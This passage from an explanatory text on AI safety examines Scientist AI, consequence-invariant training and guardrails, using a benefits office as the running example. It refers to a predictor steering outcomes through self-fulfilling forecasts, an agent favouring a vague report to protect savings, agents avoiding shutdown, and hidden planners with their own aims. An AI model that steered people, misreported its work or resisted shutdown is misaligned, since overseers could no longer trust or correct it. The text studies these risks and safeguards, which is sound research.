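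The design also restricts what an office can ask. To learn whether a new appeal form works, the office would have to introduce the form even when it never sees the oracle's answer, because otherwise there would be no result to score the answer against. The office also could not put the same question to a second oracle whenever the first answer was hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

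The counterfactual oracle still pursues reward. Its designers have only arranged matters so that manipulating people doesn't earn any.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who developed modern neural networks, leads a group that wants to build AI systems without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on three things. **Affordances** are the actions a system can take, **goal-directedness** is how far it acts to achieve goals, and **intelligence** covers its knowledge and reasoning. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances.

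Putting an oracle in a box limits its ability to act on the world. The group's proposal, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but aims to leave out the goals. One part develops theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. Scientists could use Scientist AI in their research, and it could also check the actions that AI agents propose.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later gave a formal version of this idea. It centres on a Predictor that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Training moves this probability towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating a set of initial beliefs, called the prior, on a fixed body of data. "Honest" here means that the answers depend on the prior, the model and the data, and not on the effects the answers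 will have, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

### Recording who said what

Ordinary language models learn largely by imitating what people write, and Bengio and colleagues think they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation this way. Scientist AI would instead learn from "contextualised" data, in which each record is either factual or a communication act. Factual records are direct measurements, outputs of computations or proven statements. All other records are communication acts, which state that a certain source said something on a certain date.

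The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards would go into the data as something the Society said in 2025. During training, the system must treat the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why the Society made it, so it can learn from the claim without copying it.

This would address the main fault of the fraud score described earlier, which learned from investigators' marks as if they were facts. A contextualised file would contain "an investigator marked this claim as fraudulent on 3 March". The Predictor would separately estimate whether the claim was fraudulent, and could give that a probability of only 40% if that investigator's findings were often overturned. Similarly, an employer's report that a waitress earned $16,900 in a year is compatible with many patterns of fortnightly earnings, and the Predictor should spread its probability over them.

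### Training that ignores consequences

The second ingredient is a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. The training procedure may penalise the Predictor for departing from the posterior, but it may not reward or select a Predictor for what its answers cause. This excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results. It also excludes choosing between saved versions of a model by their accuracy after deployment, so an office couldn't run ten versions in ten regions and keep the one with the most confirmed flags. The office could still include the outcomes in the data for a later training run.

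The formal version of the rule relies on symmetry. This is clearer in a simplified form of the paper's example, where a number goes up or down by 1 each day, and publishing any probability of "up" between 25% and 75% makes that the true probability. A predictor could steer the number to 10, while keeping every forecast accurate, by publishing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

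Swapping "up" and "down" throughout a future, and replacing each position by its mirror image, gives a mirrored future. If the prior treats both futures as equally likely, a consequence-invariant predictor has to give mirrored answers. If it gives "up" a probability of 75% at 5, it must give "up" 25% at −5. The steering predictor gives 75% at both, so it breaks the rule. But the rule doesn't exclude steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. How much protection the rule offers depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse this. Because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors anyway, they require the training procedure to respect the symmetries. They accept that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

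A Predictor trained like this can still forecast its own influence. It predicts 10% if the city publishes 10%, and 90% if the city publishes 90%. The design leaves the choice of which forecast to publish to the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people have audited. The city might set a rule to publish whichever accurate forecast leaves fewer households without help. The forecast would still influence what people do, but officials would have decided in which direction, and an auditor could read the rule.

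Heitzig would remove even that choice by publishing a range. His rule finds the smallest set of values that remains correct however readers narrow it down. For the hardship fund, it starts from the 30% who would claim if the city published nothing. If the city published 30%, 10% would claim, and if it published 10%, 10% would still claim. If people treat any range below 50% like a single low forecast, the rule gives 10% to 30%. That leaves out 90%, which would also come true if the city announced it. A variant of the rule includes every self-fulfilling value and gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help a manager plan next week's shifts.

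### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the release would increase the risk of a harm that people have specified in advance. The comparison is with saying nothing:

increase in risk = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose the chance of the harm is 1% if the scaffold withholds the answer and 3% if it releases it. The increase is about 1.12. If the office has set a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold withholds the answer.

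This assumes that silence is safe, which is often untrue in a benefits office. If a family gets no money until the system answers, withholding the answer might leave them with a 20% chance of missing the rent. An answer that left them with a 15% chance would then count as an improvement, although 15% is still bad. Bengio and colleagues say that settings like this need a separate analysis. An office could partly avoid the problem by paying families while an official considers any case the system doesn't answer.

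### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

Training starts from random numbers, so it could produce a dangerous Predictor by bad luck even if nothing rewards one. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it raises the odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

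If we sorted randomly initialised, untrained Predictors into groups with nearly the same training error, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, because most of the work is in the assumptions:

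- The harm must require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, so that few Predictors would cause it by accident.
- Training must not greatly favour the dangerous Predictors within a group. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to ensure this by giving the procedure no signal that points towards them.
- A perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail must be safe enough over its whole period of use. Many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to something harmful.
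- Nobody may have rigged the prior or the data so that honest predictions lead to harm.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of the first assumption using a chatbot that talks to people about their mental health. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 healthy users over 100 risky exchanges each, its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The caution is necessary because a shared cause can change such a figure completely, as it did in the earlier calculation about officials refusing an order. A single misunderstanding of what counts as harm could produce all 10,000 errors.

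Nobody can currently calculate *R* or *C* for a real system. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The right sample is also hard to obtain, because *R* concerns untrained Predictors, and those that happen to be as accurate as a well-trained one are so rare that ordinary sampling would never find them. For now, the theorem identifies what someone would have to show, but it doesn't provide a probability for an office to use in a risk assessment.

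### What a benefits office would gain

An honest Predictor could also avoid the error in the two-district audit example, where inspectors' past visits made one district look more fraudulent. Its data would include how many claims the inspectors audited in each district, so it could calculate that the fraud rate was 5% in both. If the inspectors stopped visiting the second district, it should become less certain about fraud there rather than predict less of it.

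A Predictor without a goal would also have no reason to send the vague report that the overpayment agent preferred, because it has no future savings to protect. It would likewise have no reason to pursue the other instrumental subgoals that people fear in agents, such as avoiding shutdown.

Many of the earlier failures would remain, including the case of the mother who lost €3,600 because a clerk typed the wrong country. An honest Predictor might doubt the record if other documents contradicted it, but otherwise it would be wrong despite its honesty. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude uncoordinated mistakes that result from a lack of data or computing power. Their bound also wouldn't cover her case because it applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, and hers required only one.

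They also exclude deliberate misuse. Robodebt's officials had accurate legal advice and kept it from the people who needed it, and they could have done the same with an accurate probability. The Dutch tax office could have asked a Predictor whether applicants without Dutch citizenship made more mistakes on their forms. If they did, an honest Predictor would have confirmed it, but investigating applicants for their citizenship would still have been discrimination. A minister planning something unlawful could ask it which officials were likely to refuse.

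What people learn from a predictor also depends on which questions they ask. A manager who asks how much a two-week appeal deadline would reduce recorded overpayments gets the answer €9 million. She isn't required to ask how much money entitled families would lose, so she may not learn that this figure is also €9 million.

Finally, people can build an agent around the Predictor. The 2025 proposal describes a loop in which they ask it what to do to reach a goal, follow its answer, report what happened, and ask again. An office could turn a goalless Predictor into the savings agent with a short program that repeats these steps every night. The guardrail might still help if officials kept it in place and had specified the right harm. For example, if they had listed "entitled families lose more than €1 million", it should block the plan to make appeals harder. But the proof covers only the Predictor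 and doesn't establish that an agent built around it would be safe.

The training rule conflicts with a sensible recommendation by van Amsterdam and colleagues, to run randomised trials to find out whether a model helps the people it is used on. If an office ran such a trial on twenty versions of a Predictor and kept the one whose families did best, it would be selecting a Predictor for its consequences, which the rule forbids even when the consequences are good. Using a trial only to decide whether to deploy one finished Predictor would create much less selection pressure, because the office would have no rival versions from which to pick the one that steers outcomes best.

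### Would anyone use it, and would it stay goalless?

The pressures that turn tools into agents would apply to Scientist AI too. A system that only predicts could lose out to one that searches databases, runs experiments and completes tasks. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system may do these things as long as the agency is in the scaffold, where people can read and audit it. For instance, the scaffold could look up a tax record if this made the answer to the current question more accurate. Putting the agency there is a real improvement, because readable code is easier to inspect than a neural network. But the most competitive version would then be an agent, and the proof would not cover it.

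*AI Safety* (2026) responds by making the Predictor one safeguard among several. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms, and partly independent controls supplement its assessment. This seems wise, because a guardrail that relies on the same Predictor for every judgment will repeat any systematic error the Predictor makes.

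Another worry is that a network trained only to predict might develop something like a planner with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a planner would have to show up either in the system's stated reasons or in its training error. The system gives its reasons in plain sentences, each with a probability, so an auditor might see the planning there. Keeping the aims out of those sentences would take a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which would raise the training error and should be rare. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that it can't put into sentences, and that their design only partly solves this.

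The experiments by Krueger and colleagues slightly support the training rule, because it would prohibit both methods that learned to steer in them. Population-based training keeps the copies that do well in the situations they have created, and Q-learning learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. But a hidden planner would be unlikely to arise in such small tests.

The design in the 2026 paper is also a long way from being a product. The paper states what contextualisation has to achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it. The Predictor wouldn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to convert an enormous amount of text and train a new system on it. The claims about accuracy hold only as data and computing power grow, and the paper doesn't specify how much would be enough.

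Bengio and colleagues list testing as future work and suggest some experiments. One would check that the system treats "the claim was fraudulent" differently from "an investigator said the claim was fraudulent". Another would check that its answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question. They also suggest retraining an existing language model on contextualised data, which would take fewer resources than training a new one and could show whether the method makes the model more honest.

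A benefits office could use some of these ideas before a finished Predictor exists. It could record who made each statement in a file, and when. It could also leave one forecast in 20 unread and later compare it with what happened. With 2,000 forecasts a year, this would give the office 100 cases in which its own reaction couldn't have made the forecast come true.
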